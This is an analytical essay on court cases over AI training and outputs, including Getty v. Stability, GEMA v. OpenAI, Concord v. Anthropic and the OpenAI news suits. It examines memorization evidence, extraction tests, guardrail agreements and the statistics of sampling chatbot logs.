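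Getty's reading fits the words of section 27 taken alone, but it would be very broad. Suppose a historian abroad photocopies whole books without permission while researching a new one. Even if the finished history contains no sentence from those books, someone could argue on Getty's reading that it is an infringing copy because making it involved unlawful copying. The judge's reading avoids this result.

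Her reading also lets a company train a model in a country with looser rules and then distribute it in Britain, which Getty called a way around copyright. She answered that Parliament cannot have intended the act to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. That reply is weak because the parties disputed whether the model was an infringing copy.

Getty came close to winning on the versions that Stability released for download. The judge found that people in the United Kingdom had downloaded them, perhaps millions of times, that a download counts as importation, and that Stability had known it was training on material taken from the internet without the owners' consent. But she found that people who used Stable Diffusion through Stability's website imported nothing, because the weights stayed on servers abroad. Even if Getty's theory succeeds on appeal, it will not apply to a developer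 that keeps its weights on foreign servers and offers only a chatbot or website.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. The appeal is narrow, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. A win for Getty would mean that a model can be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, not that the weights contain photographs.

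### The watermark evidence

For its trade mark claim, Getty had to show that, more probably than not, each version of Stable Diffusion had generated at least one picture with a Getty watermark and at least one with the watermark of its sister site, iStock, for users in the United Kingdom. Stability had not argued that the numbers were too small to matter, so one picture of each kind was enough. But the judge required the pictures to come from the kind of prompt that real users write.

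Getty's lawyers had used captions copied from its website, captions reworded by ChatGPT, and text of their own as prompts. Versions 1.2 to 2.1 all produced watermarks. Two later versions, XL and 1.6, produced none in 2,600 attempts, although four watermarked pictures turned up in separate experiments. Brox called the tests valid as "a proof of existence", and both experts agreed that the tests did not show how often users would see a watermark.

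Stability answered with 10,000 prompts from real users of the later versions. Only one, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and anyone might write that. The judge therefore disregarded the tests based on captions. She accepted the tests that used the phrases "news photo" and "vector art", because real users had typed these phrases and got watermarks. She also relied on users' posts, including one from a user who had asked version 2.1 for a "photo of two girls hugging" and got a Getty watermark.

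Stability had also run 1,000 prompts by real users through four versions of the model, making 4,000 pictures with each version, and reported no watermarks. The judge rightly gave this test little weight. When a sample of *n* independent pictures contains no watermarks, the true rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.075 percent for 4,000 pictures. Users of Stability's website had made 170 million pictures by October 2022, and at that rate about 127,000 of them would have had watermarks. The real uncertainty is greater, because each prompt supplied four of the pictures and the prompts came disproportionately from artists.

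Stability held over 243 million images that users had generated on its website, which would have been much better evidence. Its lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive, and Getty agreed not to ask for them. When Getty later had no example of an ordinary user getting a watermark from XL or 1.6, the judge held that Getty had chosen not to use the available evidence, and Getty lost on both versions.

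Getty won on the iStock watermarks produced by version 1 and the Getty watermarks produced by version 2, based on a few example pictures. The judge called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and refused Stability permission to appeal against them.

The watermarks are also evidence of memorization. According to the experts, the model had learned to draw the logo because it was trained on many different pictures that contained it. Training on one picture repeated many times would have led it to memorize that whole picture instead. A model can therefore retain a logo that appears on a huge number of photographs without retaining any of the photographs, most of which probably appeared only a few times in training. Popular song lyrics are more like the logo, since many websites reprint them.

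### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos" and the children's birthday song "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". GEMA had used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics, and ChatGPT had supplied large parts of them accurately. OpenAI replied that its models do not store specific training texts, that their weights reflect only what they learned from the training data as a whole, and that a user who asks for lyrics is responsible for the answer.

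As claimant, GEMA had to prove that the models had copied the songs. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics, so the court could treat that as admitted. The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It accepted from computer science research that language models can memorize training texts and that users can extract those texts. It concluded that the lyrics were in the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

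The court did not calculate the odds of a coincidence, but a rough estimate supports its conclusion. Suppose a model that had never seen a song could predict each token of a verse with a probability of 0.4, about the best that Cooper and colleagues found for passages from unseen novels. It would get 50 tokens in a row right about once in 10^20 tries. A repeated chorus is easy to predict after the first time, so only its first occurrence should count. A very short lyric would also be weaker evidence. But when a user supplies only the title and the model produces a full verse, memorization is by far the best explanation.

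The court's legal reasoning was shorter than in London. The European Union's copyright directive of 2001 gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and section 16 of the German Copyright Act gives them the same right. A copy can count as a reproduction even if people need technical help to perceive the work. The court therefore thought it irrelevant that the models hold the lyrics only as probabilities, since anyone could read the lyrics by asking ChatGPT for them.

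OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there serves no analysis. It also held OpenAI responsible for the models' answers, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and trained the models, and the users had typed only simple requests.

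The court granted GEMA an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and ruled that OpenAI owes damages. It dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed altered lyrics to their authors. The judgment was not final when issued, because either side could appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court. An appeal can challenge the court's reading of the directive and, within limits, its findings of fact.

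### Whether the law, the model or the evidence explains the split

| | *Getty* | *GEMA* |
|---|---|---|
| Did the claimant say that the weights contain its works? | No | Yes |
| Legal test | Is the imported model an "infringing copy"? | Does the model reproduce the lyrics in any form? |
| Evidence about specific works in the weights | None | Matches between nine lyrics and ChatGPT's answers |
| How often the model probably saw each work | Rarely, for most photographs | Often, since many websites reprint popular lyrics |
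| Ruling on the model | Not an infringing copy | Contains copies |

The difference in the law explains less of the difference in outcomes than one might expect. Both statutes define copying broadly enough to include unfamiliar kinds of electronic storage, and the London judge cited a ruling by the EU's highest court on cloud storage to support her reading. She held that an infringing copy must contain a copy at some point. A model that has memorized a photograph could meet that condition, so a claimant with good extraction evidence could argue for the Munich result in London without asking the court to overrule her. If the claimant in Munich had conceded that the weights contained no copies, the court there would have had no basis for finding any.

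How often a work appeared in the training data probably matters more than the kind of model, though the models do differ. Researchers have extracted some heavily duplicated pictures from Stable Diffusion, and language models have memorized very little of most books. GEMA might have had no matches to show if it had sued over nine obscure poems, and Getty would have had no reason to make the concession if it had found a famous photograph that the model reproduced on request.

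The courts therefore split mostly because of the argument Getty chose, and Getty may have chosen it because memorized photographs are rare. It overstates *Getty* for a developer to cite it as a finding that models do not contain their training data, and it overstates *GEMA* for an author to cite it as a finding that they do, because the Munich court ruled on nine texts in two models.

### Three views of memorized works

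Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that when a model has memorized part of a work, that part is in the model. US law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the aid of a machine, and a file of weights from which a novel can be extracted seems to meet that definition. According to Lemley and Cooper, the US Copyright Office has also taken the position that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, though it cited no case for this. US courts have rejected the much broader claim that a model is an unlicensed adaptation of everything it was trained on, but they have not yet decided whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorized.

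Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Cooper also co-wrote the earlier paper, which is compatible with this prediction because it explains what is in a model, a separate question from what judges will do about it.

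The prediction fits both European rulings. Users could get the nine lyrics by asking for them, while Getty had no photograph extracted from the model. The prediction also helps with harder cases, such as a passage that a model would produce once in 10^21 tries. That passage may have left a measurable trace in the weights, but it would not be straightforward to extract.

However, whether extraction is "straightforward" depends on who is trying, since it is much easier for someone who has downloaded the weights than for a chatbot user. A filter that blocks lyrics makes extraction harder for the user without changing the weights. It would be odd if the same weights stopped being a copy when the developer added the filter and became one again when somebody leaked them. Courts could avoid this by testing the model without its filters, but they would still have to decide how much effort is too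 much.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts and researchers should look at outputs instead. According to the paper, infringement does not require memorization, since a story can infringe the copyright in a novel by taking its characters and plot in new words. Memorization is also not enough to establish infringement, because a model may have memorized facts or stock phrases that nobody owns, or a work that the law allows people to copy.

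Their more ambitious claim is that extracting a work does not show that the model holds a copy of it. They compare a model to an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. The file contains all the information in the document but arguably is not a copy, because no one can retrieve that information. They also note that researchers have used brain scans to reconstruct pictures a person was looking at. Nobody would say that the brain contains a copy of the picture, and the reconstruction software fills in much of the detail from other images. They argue that extraction attacks are similarly unreliable and depend on what the attacker already knows, such as the passages from *The Great Gatsby* that researchers used as prompts.

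The encrypted file is a good comparison for text that has left only a faint statistical trace in a model. It works badly for the songs in the Munich case, because the "key" was the song's title, which every user had. The brain scan comparison fails for a similar reason. ChatGPT did not need other software to fill in missing verses, and a user who knew only a song's title could not have supplied the words.

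Haviv and colleagues also say that Getty's experiments reproduced the exact grammar and structure of its captions. Many of the prompts did, but the judge disregarded those and relied on short phrases and ordinary users' pictures. The judge therefore separated contrived prompts from realistic ones, which is close to what Haviv and colleagues recommend.

Looking only at outputs works reasonably well for a chatbot, whose developer can filter what users see. It works less well when a developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 70B, because others can then run the model without the filter. J.K. Rowling may reasonably object to that release even if no one has yet used the model to read *Harry Potter*. But if every memorized passage counted as a copy, even a developer's own backups might infringe. The best argument for a functional test is that it would treat a novel people can retrieve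 from the model as a copy, without also covering traces that no one can retrieve.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle part of this question in *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued after Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, summarised one of the publisher's articles in an answer. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether an answer that partly matches a publisher's text infringes the publisher's rights, and whether it matters that the chatbot only predicts likely words. It also asked whether training is an act of reproduction and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it.

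An Advocate General, who gives the court a non-binding opinion before it rules, has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes this as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. The Munich ruling similarly held the developer responsible for its chatbot's outputs.

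A publisher can win a claim over a chatbot's outputs without proving anything about the model's weights, because an answer that repeats a protected passage is a reproduction whether the system memorized the article or found it on the web. News publishers may find this easier than proving memorization, as GEMA did, since a model is less likely to have memorized last week's article than a famous song. But EU law lets anyone use single words and very short extracts of press publications, so a court would have to check how much of the article's wording the answer repeats.

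The court's answer on training matters more for *GEMA*. German courts must follow its interpretation of the 2001 directive and of the mining exception. A broad reading of the exception could undercut the Munich ruling, while a narrow one could expose developers to liability even if their models have memorized nothing. British courts no longer have to follow new rulings from the Court of Justice, but they may take them into account.

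## Song lyrics and disputed samples: Concord v. Anthropic

A group of American music publishers has matches for 499 songs, all obtained from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. GEMA won in Munich with matches for nine songs, but three years after the publishers sued, no court has decided what their matches prove. The two sides have spent much of *Concord v. Anthropic* arguing about how often Claude gave lyrics to ordinary users and how many attempts the publishers' investigators needed to get them.

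### Who made the copies

Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023. According to Knowing Machines' *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, they alleged copying when Anthropic collected lyrics, when it refined the model, and when Claude gave near-identical lyrics to people who asked. Their investigators had asked Claude for songs before the suit, and the complaint relied on the answers.

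Anthropic (2024) replied that whoever types the request makes the copy, so the plaintiffs themselves had engaged in the "volitional conduct" behind these outputs. Under US law, a company directly infringes copyright only if its own conduct causes the copying. For example, the owner of a photocopier does not normally directly infringe when a customer uses it to copy a book.

That argument concerns legal responsibility and does not weaken the lyrics as evidence of memorization. But the investigators' results could not show how often other users asked for lyrics.

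### The guardrail agreement and the refused injunction

The publishers wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024) reports that they asked the court to require Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to stop training future models on their songs.

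The two sides settled the first request themselves, and the court approved their agreement in January 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as the changes don't make them materially less effective. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting past the guardrails, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain how it will fix the problem or state that it will not. The publishers can then take the dispute to the court.

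The publishers' own testing would therefore be the main way to discover a breach. The agreement sets no maximum failure rate, so a few leaked songs would not prove that the guardrails had become worse. Showing that would require running the same prompts before and after a change. Anthropic has more data if, as the publishers allege, its guardrails notify it when they detect a request for lyrics, but it would not be notified of requests the guardrails fail to recognise.

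Judge Eumi Lee refused the rest of the injunction in March 2025. *AI copyright litigation* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her finding that the harm to the publishers' reputation came largely from Claude's outputs, which the agreement had dealt with, and not from training. She also considered the requested order too broad. According to Loeb & Loeb, she dismissed, with leave to amend, the claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. She ruled that it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might ask for lyrics, which gave the publishers a strong reason to look for real users in Anthropic's logs.

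### How many conversations to sample

The logs covered 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024 and held hundreds of millions of records. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen noted in her *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that searching all of them for typical uses of Claude raised problems of feasibility and burden. She ordered a "statistically significant" sample and barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample was unrepresentative.

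Anthropic's data scientist Olivia Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, pointed out that statisticians use that phrase for the results of tests, not for samples. She took the judge to mean a sample large enough to estimate how often users ask for lyrics. For a very large dataset, the number of records needed is:

*n* = *Z*² × (1 − *p*) / (*E*² × *p*)

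Here *p* is the expected share of records in which a user asks for lyrics, and *E* is the margin of error as a fraction of *p*. *Z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The publishers accepted Anthropic's assumption that *p* was 0.006 percent, at least for this calculation, so the dispute was about *E*.

| | Margin of error | Records | Lyric requests expected | Range around 0.006% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
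| Anthropic's proposal | 25% | 1 million | 60 | 0.0045–0.0075% |
| Van Keulen's order | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 | 0.0053–0.0067% |
| Publishers' proposal | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 0.0057–0.0063% |

The precision of the estimate depends on how many lyric requests the experts find, not on how many records they read. The margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of requests, so halving it takes four times as many records.

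In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers argued that a small sample would miss rare but important events, such as an Anthropic founder asking Claude for their lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had alleged "massive" infringement but were now treating lyric requests as very rare. A rare event can still happen often in a large dataset, since 0.006 percent of 100 million records is 6,000 requests. But the publishers' example was a poor argument for a larger sample, because even 24.5 million records would probably leave out any one conversation, which could be found instead by searching the founder's account.

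At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins of error from 5 to 25 percent and Chen accepted 10 to 50, so both accepted anything from 10 to 25. In her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (N.D. Cal. 2025), van Keulen chose about 11.3 percent, which requires a sample of 5 million records. Such an uneven margin suggests that she chose the sample size first. That was reasonable, since the choice within the range both experts accepted was a matter of cost. OpenAI later cited her method when it proposed a sample of ChatGPT conversations in a New York case.

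She also ordered that half the records come from before the suit and half from after it. This helps compare the two periods, but the first lasted 27 days and the second 156. Suppose that 0.01 percent of records before the suit were lyric requests and 0.002 percent afterwards. The rate in the sample would be 0.006 percent, but the true rate for the six months would be about 0.003 percent if Claude's traffic was the same every day. An expert can correct for this by weighting the two halves, but each half has a margin of error of about 16 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for the whole sample.

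Even a sample of 5 million records provides little information about a single song. As with the watermark tests in *Getty*, if *N* random records contain no requests for the song, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, which is 0.6 per million here. A dataset of 200 million records could therefore contain up to about 120 requests for it. With Anthropic's proposed sample, the limit would have been about 600.

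For the songs in the suit, the parties searched all six months of records by keyword. Where a title was distinctive, the publishers wanted every record that contained both the title and the word "lyrics", while Anthropic wanted only those where the two appeared within five words of each other. Van Keulen set the limit at 20 words. The searches produced about 15,000 records. Such searches can find actual users who received a particular song, which a random sample would probably miss, but some results only mention a song, and a search can miss requests that are phrased differently.

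In July 2026 a California judge ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million Claude records, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). The dates suggest that the order was made in the publishers' second suit, in which the judge dismissed claims in November but let the publishers amend them.

### A citation garbled by Claude

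In paragraph 9 of her declaration, Chen wrote that statisticians widely accept a 25 percent margin for extremely rare events. A footnote cited an article in *The American Statistician*. The link led to a real article, but no article with the cited title existed, and the supposed authors had never worked together. The publishers asked van Keulen to strike the whole declaration.

Anthropic's lawyers called it an honest mistake. A person had found the article through Google, and the lawyers then used Claude to format at least three citations. Claude made up a title and supplied the wrong authors, and a manual check missed the error. Van Keulen called this "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but thought it less serious than it had first appeared, because the citation referred to a real article. She doubted that a careful human check could have missed a completely different title. Judge Lee's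 rules also require a certification that the lead trial lawyer has personally verified such content, which Anthropic had not supplied.

She struck paragraph 9 and left the rest. She added that the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, and that this had influenced her decision on the sample.

The arithmetic in the struck paragraph was correct, but the claim that a 25 percent margin is standard needed support, and the footnote's other two sources provided little. One was the protocol for a trial of tobacco counselling for patients with oral cancer, and the other was a data report on a polluted waterway in Seattle. Two projects in unrelated fields could not establish what statisticians generally accept, even if both had used that margin.

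### Counting the failed prompts

The publishers had handed over the 4,659 records of their own prompts and Claude's answers that they relied on. Anthropic wanted the other records too, which presumably included many in which Claude had refused. Suppose all 4,659 contained lyrics. The investigators' success rate would be 93 percent if they had entered 5,000 prompts, but less than 1 percent if they had entered 500,000.

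Van Keulen refused the request in May 2025. Prompts that lawyers write to investigate a claim are work product, material prepared for litigation that the other side normally cannot demand, and the publishers had so far used their results only as examples. By October, however, the publishers planned to use the prompts that had produced lyrics as evidence that the guardrails did not work. She then ruled that Anthropic must be able to show "the number of times its guardrails did not fail" (quoted in Concord Music Group and Anthropic, *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order*, 2025). The publishers had to disclose how many of the 5 million sampled records were their own, and how many of those had and had not produced lyrics.

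These counts also help experts avoid mistaking investigators' prompts for customers' prompts. Suppose the sample included one in twenty of the records from before the suit, and the investigators had entered 2,000 prompts in that period. The sample would then contain about 100 of their prompts and perhaps 150 requests from real users.

The publishers resisted giving the same counts for the 15,000 keyword hits, saying the counts would be misleading because the records were not a random sample. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reports that van Keulen ordered them to provide the counts anyway. In December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025), she also ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt from their investigation after the suit, failed or successful, including those that lawyers had drafted, and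 to disclose the total number of prompts from before the suit.

The December ruling was right, because nobody can judge a guardrail from its failures alone. But the investigators' success rate may differ from the rate at which users receive lyrics, since investigators may try harder or word their requests differently. The failed prompts also have almost no bearing on whether the model memorized lyrics, since a single successful extraction can prove that it did.

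### The motions over 499 songs

In March 2026 the publishers asked for summary judgment that Anthropic had infringed all 499 works, both in training and in Claude's outputs, and that neither was fair use. Anthropic asked for judgment in its own favour in April.

The two sides disagree about why Claude was trained on lyrics. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that Anthropic's internal records prove it trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them. Anthropic says it needed essentially all the text on the public web and that the lyrics were a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Anthropic also compares Claude's learning to human reading, according to Konnath's *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.'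 IP Fight* (2026).

Both accounts may be partly true, because a company can collect lyrics by accident and later train its chatbot to supply them. The publishers also argue that no evidence connects their lyrics to Claude's other abilities, such as writing code. Anthropic could test this by training two small models, one with lyrics and one without. But if the lyrics made no difference, it would face the same problem as Ross, because it did not need to copy them. Its best answer is that lyrics would be difficult to remove from so much text. That answer is weaker for well-known songs, since software that can recognise a lyric in Claude's output could probably recognise many in the training data.

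The publishers say that Claude produced exact or nearly exact lyrics for each of the 499 works when their investigators asked for them directly. Robert Leonard, a linguistics expert, compared the texts and confirmed the overlap. This is strong evidence that Claude had memorized the songs. It also distinguishes the case from *Bartz*, in which the authors alleged no infringing output. The publishers argue that Anthropic caused the copying by choosing the training data and building the system, and that copies made for a plaintiff's investigator count as infringement.

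PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises Anthropic's reply that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer and that many of the disputed outputs came from the publishers' own agents. The publishers have said they will rely on records of other users among the 15,000 keyword hits. Even a few such records would show that investigators were not the only people who got lyrics, though they would not settle whether Anthropic or the user made the copy.

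That question matters more now because the publishers dropped their claims over users' infringement the night before Anthropic filed its motion. Lee had allowed those claims to proceed in October 2025. If she decides that users make the copies, the publishers will have no remaining copyright claim over outputs in this suit.

The publishers also argue that new lyrics written by Claude dilute the market for human ones, a theory Judge Chhabria outlined in *Kadrey*. Anthropic cites Universal's March 2026 statement to investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The statement covers Universal's royalties as a whole and does not rule out later harm to lyricists, but it is awkward for Universal, which as a plaintiff needs evidence of damage.

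### Which outputs the case is about

Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. She seemed open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might also be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the case. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing, on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

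Her frustration is understandable, because the publishers' evidence covers several kinds of output that raise different questions.

| Output | Evidence of memorization? | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A song's lyrics, when the user asks for them | Strong | Whether Anthropic or the user makes the copy |
| A song's lyrics, when the user asks for something else | Strong | The same, but it is harder to blame the user |
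| Lyrics mixed with other text | Depends on how much wording survives | Whether the mixture is fair use |
| New lyrics that copy no protected wording | None | Whether they harm the market for songs |

A count of "lyric outputs" that combined these rows would be of little use to Lee. The 0.006 percent in the sampling formula was an assumption about requests for lyrics, so it does not cover the second row or measure how many requests succeeded. To estimate how often each kind of output occurs, the experts would have to sort the sampled records by category, and some categories might contain only a few examples.

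Lee had not ruled on the motions by early December 2026.

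## Twenty million conversations: the OpenAI copyright litigation

The largest dispute over chatbot output is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. A dozen suits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft came before him together in April 2025, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

The New York Times filed its complaint in December 2023 with an exhibit of a hundred examples in which GPT-4 had continued the newspaper's articles almost word for word. According to The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*, OpenAI replied that the Times had used "deceptive prompts". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that more than two years later, OpenAI was still asking for those prompts and for permission to question the consultant who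 had worked on the exhibit.

The exhibit is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorized those articles, however contrived the prompts were. But it doesn't show how often readers get articles from ChatGPT. This raises the question of whether a court should judge a model by what someone can make it output or by what ordinary users receive. The Times could prompt the model itself, but only OpenAI had evidence of what users received.

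### How the publishers got the logs

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), but it normally deletes those that users erase or mark as temporary. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. OpenAI answered that it had no way to save only the conversations that mentioned their work. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages discovery in these cases, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to fight "any demand that compromises our users' privacy", but Stein left the order in place in June, as Law360 reports.

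The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and offered to search it for conversations involving the publishers. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about outputs. A letter quoted by Willison (2025) compared the demand to letting people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

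Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing details that could identify users. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein thought its users had a weaker privacy interest than people who are wiretapped, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He also agreed with Wang that conversations containing no copied articles "may still be relevant to OpenAI’s fair use defense", according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

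That last reason is the most persuasive. If OpenAI wants to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for things a newspaper does not offer, the publishers need the other conversations to check that claim. A search for the publishers' names would also miss any article that ChatGPT reproduced without naming its source.

The first version OpenAI delivered, in December 2025, was hardly usable. An AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, a number Wang called "mind boggling". OpenAI supplied a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation.

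### Twenty-four matches

All sides asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation. It also lists the rates that the publishers' experts found.

| Whose expert | Reported rate | Equivalent in 20 million conversations |
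|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The Intercept's rate works out to 0.4 of a conversation in the 20 million sample, so its expert must have searched a larger set. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) mentions 108 million conversations, which is the sum of the sample and the 88 million older logs. In a set of that size, the Intercept's rate would mean about two cases.

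If each publisher's expert looked only for that publisher's articles, the four rates can be added, giving 1.4 cases per million conversations, compared with 1.2 for OpenAI's expert. The two sides would then barely disagree about how many verbatim matches the logs contain.

As with the lyric requests in *Concord*, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of cases found. With 24 cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 36 per 20 million conversations, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million. A sample of this size would contain 24 or more cases less than about one time in forty if the true average were below 15, and 24 or fewer just as rarely if it were above 36.

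If the sample is representative, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 cases. *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2025) puts the sample at less than 0.05 percent of what OpenAI has stored, so the full store would hold more than 40 billion conversations and at least about 48,000 cases. These figures cover only the articles in the suits. In the suits brought by book authors, OpenAI says that at most 0.00007 percent of logs contained text from their books, typically a few dozen words (MLex, *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims*, 2026).

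The rate is also much higher if one excludes unrelated conversations, such as those about recipes or code. According to OpenAI, the publishers conceded that fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations had anything to do with their claims. If the 24 cases are among those, ChatGPT copied an article verbatim in more than 1.2 percent of the relevant conversations. That percentage is the better measure of how the system handles questions about the publishers' work, but the total number of cases is more useful for estimating how many readers they might lose.

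### Matching rules, filters and web browsing

The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI cites from the logs are 29 and 43 words long. The usual extraction test requires about 37 words, so at least the shorter passage would not qualify. Neither would replace an article for most readers. The passages in the Times exhibit ran to hundreds of words.

A verbatim count can be too low because it leaves out the near-verbatim copies and close summaries that the Times complained of. It can also be too high if it includes quotations the newspaper doesn't own, such as a politician's statement. According to PPC Land, when the Times and the Daily News group compared their articles with OpenAI's training data, they first removed quoted material, then required a shared run of 16 words and a match for 80 percent of the article's three-word sequences. That rule suits a search for whole articles but would miss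 a chatbot answer that copied two paragraphs. Whether a summary infringes is a legal question rather than a matter of counting, and Stein has already ruled that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas.

An average over two years can hide the effect of a filter. If 5 million of the 20 million conversations took place before OpenAI introduced one, and all 24 cases were among them, the rate would be 4.8 per million before the filter and close to zero afterwards. The older logs are therefore better evidence of what the models did with fewer safeguards. PPC Land reports that the experts identified 68 alleged cases in the 108 million conversations in their opening reports, or 0.63 per million, which does not suggest that verbatim copying was common before the filter. The comparison is rough because the experts may not have searched both sets in the same way.

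Web browsing also complicates the count. Since early 2023, ChatGPT has been able to turn a user's question into a search query, get links and short extracts from Microsoft's Bing, choose some of the pages and fetch their text. If it then repeats a paragraph from a fetched article, the match is not evidence that the model memorized it. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's complaint that the publishers confuse this kind of retrieval with memorization.

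The distinction is sound, but it also limits what OpenAI can conclude from the low rate. More than 95 percent of the Times articles in the suit date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two thirds from before 1981. Few people ask a chatbot for those articles. Someone who wants today's news will probably get an answer based on browsing, so the fact that ChatGPT seldom reproduces old articles from its training data is weak evidence of whether it replaces visits to the newspaper's website. OpenAI replies that browsing extracts facts, which nobody owns, and that for over 96 percent of the alleged copies it received only a short extract from Bing.

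### What the experts could force out

The experts also ran tests with their own prompts. OpenAI's expert tested 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the rule used for the Getty watermarks, up to about 0.4 percent of articles could still produce a match, which would be as many as 45,000 of the 10.8 million articles the publishers are suing over. The expert then used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, each from a different news outlet, and recovered 2.3 percent of their text on average.

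Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, models that OpenAI had not released and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot change. According to OpenAI, they still got partial copies of less than 2.6 percent of the articles, and those copies contained on average less than 4.4 percent of an article's text.

OpenAI presents these results as reassuring, and for a typical article they are. But 2.6 percent of the Times's six million articles alone would be nearly 160,000 articles. The average can also be low even when some articles are reproduced in full. If three articles in a hundred were reproduced in full, along with 1 percent of each of the others, the average would be about 4 percent.

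### The publishers' case against the sample

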